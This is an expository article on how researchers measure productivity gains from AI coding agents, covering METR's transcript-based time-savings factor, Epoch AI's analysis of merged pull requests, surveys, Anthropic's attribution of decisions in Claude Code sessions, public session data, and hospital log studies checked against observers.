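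People don't necessarily delegate what an agent can do. Three quarters of the freelancers' recordings show no use of AI, although it was allowed and agents could handle parts of many of the tasks. The recordings don't show whether those freelancers distrusted AI, had no suitable tool or preferred to do the work themselves.

A step can also help the person doing it in ways that aren't clear from its name. Someone who cleans a dataset by hand may notice that one region's figures look odd, and use that when writing the report. In the recordings that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared, agents usually reached the same main goal as people but often left out extra ones, such as looking for help or closing unneeded windows. Eight of the 20 goals observed among sighted users involved verification or managing windows. A manager who planned the work from the main goals alone would not have assigned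 the verification to anyone.

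## Estimating time saved from coding-agent transcripts

Transcripts don't show how long a person would have taken to do the same work by hand, so researchers have begun asking language models to estimate it. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. METR wanted a cheaper alternative to randomised trials, since many developers would no longer agree to work without AI.

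The analysis produces a ratio called the time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

If an expert would need six hours for work that took a staff member two hours with Claude Code, the time-saving factor is 3. Deng took this ratio from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which Claude read 100,000 chatbot conversations and estimated how long the work would take with and without AI. Its estimates gave an average saving of 80%, or a factor of 5, but Anthropic could not count work outside the conversation, such as checking the answers. METR also used a model to estimate the time without AI, but calculated the time with AI from the time stamps on people's messages.

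### Ten minutes for each active window

METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many messages or sessions it covered.

Suppose the analyst has two sessions open between 9:00 and 10:00. She sends messages at 9:02, 9:04, 9:31 and 9:58 in one and at 9:05 in the other. The messages at 9:02, 9:04 and 9:05 fall in the same ten-minute window, so she has three active windows, which count as 30 minutes of her time. If the model judge estimates that an expert would have needed three hours, the factor is 6. If she was paying attention for the whole hour, reading the agents' changes between messages, the factor is 3.

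This rule misses silent reading. Two people who type in the same windows get the same factor, even if one reads every changed line and the other reads none. The rule can also count too much time, because a one-word reply counts as a whole window. In the sales script episode, the analyst sent two prompts four and a half minutes apart. Her 7 minutes of work would count as 10 or 20, depending on when she started.

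The factor also depends on the length of the window. With five-minute windows, only 20 minutes of the analyst's hour would count, and the factor would rise to 9. With 20-minute windows, the whole hour would count, and the factor would be 3.

Claude Code can also start new sessions by itself, and the prompts it writes for them may look as if a person typed them. Deng checked 100 supposedly typed messages from the most advanced user and found none that were obviously machine-written.

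### What the judge counts

Many transcripts were long, so one model, GPT-4o, first summarised what the agent had done between the person's messages, leaving the code changes intact. A second model, GPT-5, then read the shortened transcript and decided which requests had succeeded. It estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the successful output. METR told it to leave out:

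- failed tasks, where the person had objected to the result
- setting up and managing agents
- work the person had abandoned, such as a feature they decided they no longer wanted
- explanations of code that the agent had written in the same session
- repairs of trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would not have
- the writing of long planning documents, though the time needed to arrive at the design still counted

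For the sales script, the judge should therefore count only once the work of leaving out refunds, and add no time for the version that subtracted them twice.

The judge infers success from what the person writes next. Signs of success include "looks good", a request that builds on the result, and a move to a new topic without complaint. Signs of failure include "try again", a request to revert the change, and confusion about incorrect output. If the agent fails and the person then leaves the session, the judge should allow zero minutes.

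These rules usually treat silence as approval. Deng found that the judge tended to count a session as successful when the person quit without objecting, although some of these people may have given up. The judge also reads each transcript separately, so if someone abandons a session and restarts the task in a new one, it may credit both attempts. It may also credit work that the person undid the next day.

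### Testing the judge

Nobody repeated the tasks without AI, so METR could only compare the judge's estimates with people's. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for eight others using only the resulting code changes and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, but sometimes further off. A threefold error would turn a true time-savings factor of 4 into 12 or 1.3. Random errors partly cancel over many tasks, but Deng claims only that the method can help distinguish factors of 1, 10 and 100.

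The correlation between the judge's estimates and the human ones was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Deng compares this with two results from Anthropic's study, 0.67 for software developers and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison makes METR's judge look better than it should, because Anthropic checked estimates against the time developers had recorded on 1,000 tasks, while METR checked its judge's estimates against human estimates. Claude also had only the title and description of each task, while METR's judge could see the finished code.

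A high correlation can also hide a consistent bias. If a judge tripled every human estimate, the correlation would be 1, but every factor would be three times too high. METR's judge gave longer times than people did in most of the 34 cases.

METR also asked several staff members, at the end of a few working days, how many times faster they had been with Claude Code. All their answers were below the speedup calculated from their transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. If people still overestimate AI's help, as they did in METR's first trial, the judge's figures are even further above the true speedup than they are above these answers. However, the staff knew about that trial and may have lowered their answers because of it.

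### Seven people and their agents

METR reports factors from about 1.5 to 13, a range that includes the margins of error. The best estimates for individuals run from 2.1 to 11.6:

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Main agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 26 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 19 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 18 |
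| D | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 20 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 11 |

Staff member A worked very differently from the others. A often had ten or more terminal sessions open, switched between projects, and wrote detailed plans with instructions for checking the work. Agents could then sometimes run for one to three hours or more without help.

People who ran more agents at once generally had higher factors, partly because the judge adds up every agent's output but counts the person's ten minutes only once. This is a sensible way to account for the person's time, but any output the judge credits raises the factor, whether or not anyone needed it. The kind of work may also matter, since large tasks with clear instructions are easier to run in parallel and agents may save more time on them.

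A's most extreme transcript had a factor of 196. A sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 tools for working with knowledge graphs, which the judge estimated would have taken an expert 785 minutes. The factor implies that A spent four minutes on it. For single-transcript factors, METR split each window between the sessions active in it, so A must have been working with other agents at the same time. Four minutes is hardly enough to read an evaluation of 23 tools, let alone check it. If A had spent another half hour reading silently, the factor would have fallen to 23.

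The daily totals are also hard to interpret as ordinary productivity. If the ratio uses A's 11.3 hours, a factor of 11.6 means A produced about 130 hours of expert work on an average day, more than three normal working weeks.

The transcripts were a by-product of normal work, so no camera affected how people behaved, but METR had to leave out those containing confidential information. METR doesn't name the seven staff members, though colleagues could probably recognise A from the description.

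### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Deng believes the real productivity gain is substantially lower than the time-savings factor. One reason is that people use Claude Code for tasks where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out their other work. Another is that people usually work on things they know well, so they would have finished sooner than the experienced engineer whose time the judge estimates.

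The hardest problem is extra work that people do only because AI makes it quick. In the second part of the validation, the staff member would not have done 3.5 of the eight code changes without AI, and these made up about 47% of that person's estimated time. If the factor is 4 and this extra work is worth nothing, each hour with Claude Code replaces only 2.1 hours of work that the person would otherwise have done.

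Anthropic also found in a survey of its employees that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including useful but inessential tools such as interactive dashboards. Engineers in the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) said they used agents for tasks they would otherwise have put off, and that some of the output was not valuable.

Even an accurate factor for coding would not apply to the whole day. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, for a total of 20 hours instead of eight. The factor for the day is therefore 2.5.

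But without AI the researcher would never have attempted those 20 hours of work. METR (2026) addresses this in a note on task substitution, which distinguishes three ways of measuring the gain from AI. Applied to Deng's example, and assuming that the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI, they give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: how much faster is the work people did before AI? | 8 hours before; 1 hour of coding and 4 of meetings with AI | 1.6 times |
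| Value: how much more is a day's work worth? | Depends on how useful the extra code is | Between 1.6 and 2.5 times |
| New tasks: how long would today's work have taken before AI? | 20 hours before; 8 hours with AI | 2.5 times |

METR illustrates the middle row with a formula in which the value of a day is the square root of the amount of coding times the amount of meetings. The researcher now does four times as much coding and the same amount of meetings, so the value doubles. A different formula could give an answer closer to either end of the range.

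The gap widens when AI greatly speeds up one task. In its later survey, METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Measured by how long the new set of tasks would have taken without AI, the academic is 3.9 times as productive, since 36 hours of other work plus 120 hours for the website makes 156 hours. If the website hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

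The upper bound is "soft" because someone may save even more time on work that the transcripts leave out, such as writing with a chatbot. The order of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

### Judging merged code

Epoch AI, a research organisation, adapted the method to public code. It used pull requests (proposed code changes) from the repository for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Epoch had three models estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce each merged change by hand, and took the median.

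The analysis covers 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026, but its main results concern 41 core contributors. Epoch added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day. A daily total above 24 hours is more work than an engineer could have done by hand that day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 estimated hours | Days with at least 24 estimated hours |
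|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2.0% at the start represents only two days. The rise from 1.0% in late 2025 to 8.2% is better evidence, though Epoch's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat 844 days from at most 41 people as independent observations.

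A merged pull request is a clearer sign of success than a user's silence, because someone on the project decided to include the code. But Epoch has no measure of how long anyone worked, so it can't calculate a time savings factor. It divides a pull request's estimated hours equally among the days on which its author saved changes. If someone worked on a change for a week but saved it only once, all the hours would be assigned to that one day.

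The level also depends heavily on the judges. They ranked pull requests almost identically, but for the median pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice the estimates, the share of days above 24 hours in the last quarter would be 25.1% instead of 8.2%. A constant error would not remove the upward trend, but an error that grew as agents changed how people write code might.

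Epoch warns that METR's validation does not carry over, because its judges saw code changes and descriptions instead of transcripts. Epoch did rerun 20 estimates with more reasoning, which changed the median estimate by about 10%. This shows that the judges were fairly consistent, but it doesn't show whether their estimates were accurate.

### Asking people about value

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median answer for speed was three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2.

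One value question asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The third asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. Someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work with it should have answered "half" to the third question, but the answers to these questions differed noticeably.

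The gap between speed and value would make sense if people use AI for extra work of lower value, and METR was surprised that it was not larger. But people may also struggle to imagine their work without AI, and the survey has no recordings or logs to check their answers against. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial found that it slowed developers down. The trial involved different people and measured time instead of value, but the contrast is a reason to treat the survey answers with caution.

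Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew the first trial's results.

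### Why the figures cannot be averaged

A newer METR pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problems of imagined working times and task choice. All participants tried to make the same script for training a model run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time with one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the speedup is the gain from one model over another, not from AI as a whole.

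| Source | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's transcripts | Estimated expert time divided by the person's active time, for work with Claude Code | About 1.5 to 13 |
| Epoch AI | Share of contributor-days with merged code worth at least 24 expert hours | 8.2% in the latest quarter |
| METR's survey, speed | People's own estimates of how much faster they work | Median of 3 |
| METR's survey, value | People's own estimates of how much more valuable their work is | Medians of 1.4 to 2 |
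| METR's fixed task | Time to reach the same result with an older model, divided by the time with a newer one | 1.8 |

Averaging helps when several measurements of the same quantity contain different random errors, but these figures measure different quantities and would differ even if each were exact. For the researcher with four hours of meetings, the factor is 4 for coding, 2.5 for the whole day and 2 for the value of the work. The average, 2.8, doesn't describe any of the three.

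## Who decides what in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions to distinguish people who give an agent a detailed design from those who accept whatever it proposes. Estimates of time saved don't show this difference, because both groups can save the same amount of time. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes sessions in other companies' code editors and single prompts sent without a conversation, many of which come from automated programs.

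### Listing and crediting decisions

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each transcript and lists the meaningful decisions. It sorts them into planning (the goal, the general approach and the test for being finished) and execution (details such as the programming language, the files to edit and the code itself). It then attributes each decision to the person or to Claude, which gives the person's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

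Suppose the analyst asks Claude Code for a monthly sales report by region that leaves out refunds. In later prompts she tells it that the totals must match the finance department's ledger and that the columns should keep their old names. The classifier might list nine decisions:

| Decision | Kind | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Report sales by region and month | Planning | Analyst |
| Leave out refunds | Planning | Analyst |
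| Count the report as done when it matches the ledger | Planning | Analyst |
| Write a new script instead of changing the old one | Planning | Claude |
| Keep the old column names | Execution | Analyst |
| Use Python | Execution | Claude |
| Put the refund rules in a separate file | Execution | Claude |
| Match refunds to sales by order number | Execution | Claude |
| Test the script on one month | Execution | Claude |

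The analyst made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%). Each decision counts equally, however much depends on it. The shares also depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. If it had listed five more of Claude's edits separately, her execution share would have fallen to 10%.

### What people kept for themselves

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. People's overall share also depends on how many decisions of each kind there were. At these rates, a person would make 42% of all decisions in a session with four planning and five execution decisions, but 28% if there were twenty execution decisions.

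A typical session had about four prompts. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt. Claude took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

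The classifier also rated each person's expertise at the task at hand, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python can therefore count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow.

A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step up the five-point expertise scale. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

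### When nobody objects

Claude also had to decide how to handle orders that customers had partly returned. It dropped them from the report instead of subtracting the refunds, and the analyst never mentioned it. This tenth decision looks like planning because it changes the sales figures, but it appears in the session only as a line of code.

| How a coder treats the tenth decision | Her planning share | Her execution share |
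|---|---|---|
| Planning, by Claude | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Execution, by Claude | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Planning, by the analyst, because she let it stand | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

If she read the line and agreed with it, one could reasonably say that she made the decision, but if she never saw it, Claude did. The transcript is the same in both cases, and Anthropic's main report doesn't describe a rule for attributing decisions that the user doesn't comment on.

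The share of the agent's code that people keep is also ambiguous evidence. In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, people committed 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote practically all the code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. The researchers point out that the higher rate could mean either that the output was closer to what people wanted or that people scrutinized it less.

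A person's silence is more informative when the software has asked a question. Claude Code can present a plan before changing anything. In the public sessions, presenting a plan accounted for 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a person interrupted. Some people evidently do judge a plan when shown one, so not objecting to a plan is better evidence of a decision than not objecting to a line of code. Even then, a person may approve a plan without reading it.

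Giving unchallenged decisions their own category and reporting a range would be more accurate. The analyst's planning share would then be 60% to 80%, depending on whether she noticed what happened to the partial refunds.

### Inferring success and trouble

Anthropic could not observe whether anyone used the finished work, so it inferred success from the transcripts. For "judged success", a classifier labelled each session as succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or no clear goal. "Verified success" also required at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the person's explicit approval. Counting approval may favour people who tend to confirm that they got what they wanted, which Anthropic suggests is one reason managers had the highest verified success rate of any occupation.

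Another classifier scored sessions for signs of failure, including errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing and complaints from the person. The score does not distinguish an agent's own retries from repeated corrections that take up a person's time.

| Outcome | Novices | People with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
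| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the person's broad occupational group. "Abandoned" means the session failed and nobody wrote any code, so a failed request for an explanation would count as abandoned even if the person kept trying to the end.

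The method may also account for part of the link between expertise and success. The same model inferred both from the same transcript, and people whose sessions go smoothly have more chances to sound precise and need fewer corrections from Claude. The outcome of a session may also influence how the model rates the person's expertise. Rating expertise from the first prompt alone would avoid this.

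### Two checks on the classifiers

Anthropic compared some of the labels with telemetry, which recorded changed lines in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the classifier can identify the type of session. It doesn't test the decision shares, because telemetry doesn't show whose idea a change was. The figure also doesn't show how many sessions with other labels changed code.

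In the other check, a stronger model agreed with the classifiers "on the majority of sessions", which could mean 51% or 95% of them. They might also agree because both credit every unchallenged choice to the agent.

Anthropic argues that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. Ratings of the public sessions give this some support. Two members of the Baumann et al. team independently rated the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.50, where 1 means identical scores. They ranked the sessions fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.76) but gave them different scores. They agreed more closely on whether a prompt objected to the agent's work, with a kappa of 0.89.

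When people disagree, their agreement scores are worth publishing because they show how precisely the question can be answered. A useful test of the decision shares would have two people list the decisions in a sample of short sessions and credit each one to the user or the AI, then ask the users which choices they had noticed.

### Longer runs, same decisions

Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had studied the division of work through usage logs. It measured how long Claude Code ran before stopping, how often people let it act without approving each step, and how often they interrupted it.

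The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, which could explain part of the difference.

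Any of these measures can change while the decision shares stay the same. The run gets longer if the analyst's test covers ten years of sales instead of one month, and shorter if the model is faster, but neither changes who decides what. She can turn on automatic approval after writing a detailed design and still make most of the planning decisions, while someone who approves every command by hand may have had no say in the approach. An interruption can take a decision back from the agent, and 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

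The number of actions per prompt is ambiguous for the same reason. It is high both when Claude controls the planning and when an expert writes the prompt, so a long chain of actions can follow from either a vague request or a very exact one.

### What the analysts can see

For the June study, Anthropic's analysts processed the 400,000 transcripts with an internal tool now called Anthropic Insights, and nobody at the company read the transcripts themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the tool works. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers each one for every conversation. The tool adds up the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It groups similar free-text answers, and Claude writes a description of each group. The researcher sees only the descriptions and counts, and the results leave out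 groups with too few conversations or accounts.

This protects people much better than handing their transcripts to analysts, although the model still infers personal details from them. In the June study, it inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names, legal documents or clinical data. Anthropic never links these labels to identifiable users. For a later release of grouped data, it had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify people. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project.

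The same protection makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to catch the error. In a trial with outside researchers, Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it strongly suspected a wording error. The appendix also cautions that if a question demands a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is little evidence. A question that asks who made each decision and allows only two answers carries the same risk when a decision was shared or made without comment.

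Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the June study with a different rule for silence, look at the sessions on which two models disagreed, or have people classify a sample by hand. This matters more because Anthropic sells Claude Code and used its own model to grade the sessions. It also suits the company to find that people stay in charge of the planning and that their expertise helps. That may well be true, but readers have to rely on the company's account of its own data.

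The trial in spring 2026 partly opened up the data. METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford wrote their own questions, and Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. METR asked about time saved, and its questions covered roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The groups were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they too received only descriptions and counts, so they could not check the answers against the conversations.

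### Sessions that anyone can read

*SWE-chat*, the public collection by Baumann and colleagues, addresses this problem better because anyone can open a session and recode it. The sessions come from developers who had installed Entire, a logging tool that records whether the agent or the person wrote each line.

Agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%. People objected in about 46% of prompts, and this rate was much the same whether they or the agent had written the code. Evidently, a person can let an agent write nearly all the code and still direct it closely.

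The 46% comes from a small model that the researchers chose partly for its low cost. In a test of whether it could recognize objections, it classified 79 of 100 prompts correctly. If its error rate was the same in the full data, the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, though it would be close to 46% if false alarms and missed objections were about equally common. Readers can calculate this range because the researchers published the test.

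The public data also differ from Anthropic's on one point. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 4.5%. The difference may be due to the period, the users, or what each study counted as a question. Anthropic's transcripts are not public, so outside researchers cannot compare the two sets directly.

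However, *SWE-chat* cannot substitute for Anthropic's data. It has 589 users to Anthropic's 235,000. Its users are all early adopters working in public, and 16% of its sessions come from the repository of the company behind the logging tool. The collection also misses any session that a user gave up on and discarded entirely. The average success score is 73 out of 100, but it would fall to 59 if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero.

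The logs are linked to saved code, so researchers can also examine the code a session produced. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on each commit. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 added lines where agents had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. The overall rate was 0.13, so the great majority of the lines must have come from human-only commits. If many of those lines were in large imported or generated files, the human rate would understate the rate for code that people type themselves.

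### From activity to shipped software

A session that ends well may still produce software that nobody releases or uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work beyond the session by linking Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools to public activity on GitHub. The data cover more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when unrecorded AI use was less common. They also matched on activity in the 12 weeks before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check whether it produced false effects. Developers still chose when to adopt, so the estimates could be too high if some took up an agent because they were about to start a big project.

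Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%, which includes commits the agents made themselves. The effect was much smaller at later stages of the work:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
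| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone has to review and combine the code before a release, and more code does not make up for a shortage of that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. To see what this implies, let *X* be the supply of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration:

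*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1, output *Y* is also 1. Tripling the code with the same human effort raises output by only 24%, and even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it by more than 26%.

The researchers then looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them, and the researchers cannot tell which from the data. The study also does not cover software that companies build for internal use, which might be useful without ever being released.

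People's impressions of their work can also differ from the logs. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of telemetry from JetBrains' programming tools, with 151.9 million events from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. They pasted in more code from outside sources and switched contexts more often. In a separate survey, 62 developers who used AI reported that they had become more productive but had noticed little other change in how they worked.

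The survey and the logs cover different groups of people, so the contrast does not show that any individual misjudged their own habits. Only about 5% of the developers JetBrains invited completed the survey. The survey also covered switching between "different tasks or thought processes", while the logs recorded only activity in the programming tool. A large number of deletions might come from developers who carefully discard an agent's bad code, or from developers who ask for several drafts and keep one.

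## Hospital activity logs checked against observers

Most of the large studies of coding agents have only logs, so researchers cannot tell how closely those logs match what people did. In medicine, however, researchers have long followed hospital staff and timed their work, and hospital software logs what staff do in patients' records. Several studies have compared the observers' timings with the logs for the same hours.

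### An observer with a timer

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Sinsky and colleagues had observers time 57 US physicians during office hours, for 430 hours in total. For after-hours work, they relied on diaries kept by 21 of the physicians.

*Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* (Ballermann, Shaw and colleagues, 2011) describes how observers used WOMBAT to record shifts in two intensive care units in Edmonton, Canada. New observers trained for at least 12 hours and practised by timing the same person's work alongside an experienced observer. They worked alone only once the two agreed at 85% or better on total time and number of tasks, though not necessarily on when each task took place.

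The observers carried a handheld computer and a list of task definitions. Telling a patient about a drug's side effects counted as a medication task, for example, while most other conversation with patients counted as direct care. When a nurse began a new task, the observer selected it and pressed a button, which also marked the end of the previous task.

If the nurse started talking to a colleague while writing notes, the observer added the conversation as a second task. If her pager went off, the observer recorded an interruption. Because each simultaneous task counts in full, the task times can add up to more than the length of the shift.

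Staff could refuse to take part, and only 87 of 215 nurses agreed, compared with 32 of 35 senior doctors. If the nurses who refused worked differently from those who agreed, the results would not represent all the nurses, and better-trained observers would not have fixed that.

### From log entries to minutes

US hospitals must keep an audit log of who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did. The logs exist to monitor access, so they record when actions happened but not how long the work took. Even so, *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) found 85 studies that had used them to examine clinical work.

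To get minutes from a log, researchers add up the gaps between entries. They also need an inactivity cut-off, the longest gap they will still treat as continuous work. Suppose a doctor's log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry | Gap before the next entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Opens a patient's record | 40 seconds |
| 9:00:40 | Opens test results | 3 minutes |
| 9:03:40 | Opens an earlier note | 30 seconds |
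| 9:04:10 | Starts a new note | 4 minutes |
| 9:08:10 | Signs the note | 7 minutes |
| 9:15:10 | Opens another record | 30 seconds |
| 9:15:40 | Logs out | |

Researchers also have to decide what to do with gaps longer than the cut-off. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* drops every gap over five minutes. Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, used a one-minute cut-off but credited one minute of work for each longer gap. If *g* is the length of a gap and *c* the cut-off, the two rules are:

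dropping long gaps: time = Σ *g*, for gaps with *g* ≤ *c*

crediting long gaps: time = Σ min(*g*, *c*)

The same seven entries then give four totals:

| | One-minute cut-off | Five-minute cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Longer gaps dropped | 1 min 40 s | 8 min 40 s |
| Longer gaps credited up to the cut-off | 4 min 40 s | 13 min 40 s |

If the doctor spent three minutes reading the results, four minutes typing the note and seven minutes at a bedside, she used the record for 8 minutes and 40 seconds in total. Only the five-minute cut-off with long gaps dropped gives that figure. But if she was on the phone for the three minutes after she opened the results, instead of reading them, the log would be identical and the figure would be three minutes too high.

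Researchers and software companies use very different cut-offs for when a user counts as inactive. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 later studies. Epic, a major supplier of health record software, stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke. Its competitor Cerner mainly uses 45 seconds, and researchers working from raw logs have used cut-offs from 30 seconds to five minutes. Of the 58 studies that reported time in active use, only 34 described how they defined it or cited a description.

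A cut-off that suits one log may not suit another. In *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data*, Magon, Helkey and colleagues (2023) compared 53.7 million log entries from 242 physicians with Epic's own figures for the same people. The cut-offs that best reproduced Epic's figures ranged from 90 to 360 seconds, depending on the activity. These are far longer than Epic's five-second cut-off, presumably because Epic counts every click and keystroke, while the raw log has fewer entries. The comparison shows only how to reproduce Epic's figures, which may be wrong.

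Logs miss work done outside the record, such as a phone call or an examination, whatever cut-off is used. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* therefore uses observers during the shift and logs for work in the record afterwards.

### How large the errors are

Only nine of the 85 studies in the 2020 review checked their measures by direct observation. The table lists the comparisons for which the review reports minutes, followed by two from Sinha and colleagues.

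| What researchers measured | Log | Observation | Error in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record use per visit, largest overestimate | 4.3 min | 3.0 min | +43% |
| Record use per visit, largest underestimate | 1.6 min | 2.4 min | −33% |
| Length of appointment, first study | 13.8 min | 13.3 min | +4% |
| Length of appointment, second study | 19.4 min | 22.5 min | −14% |
| Length of appointment, third study | 24.4 min | 18.9 min | +29% |
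| Time logged in per day (Sinha and colleagues, medians) | 61 min | 63 min | −3% |
| Active time per day (Sinha and colleagues, medians) | 10 min | 47 min | −79% |

The review prints the minutes in the second row in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since it describes the result as an underestimate.

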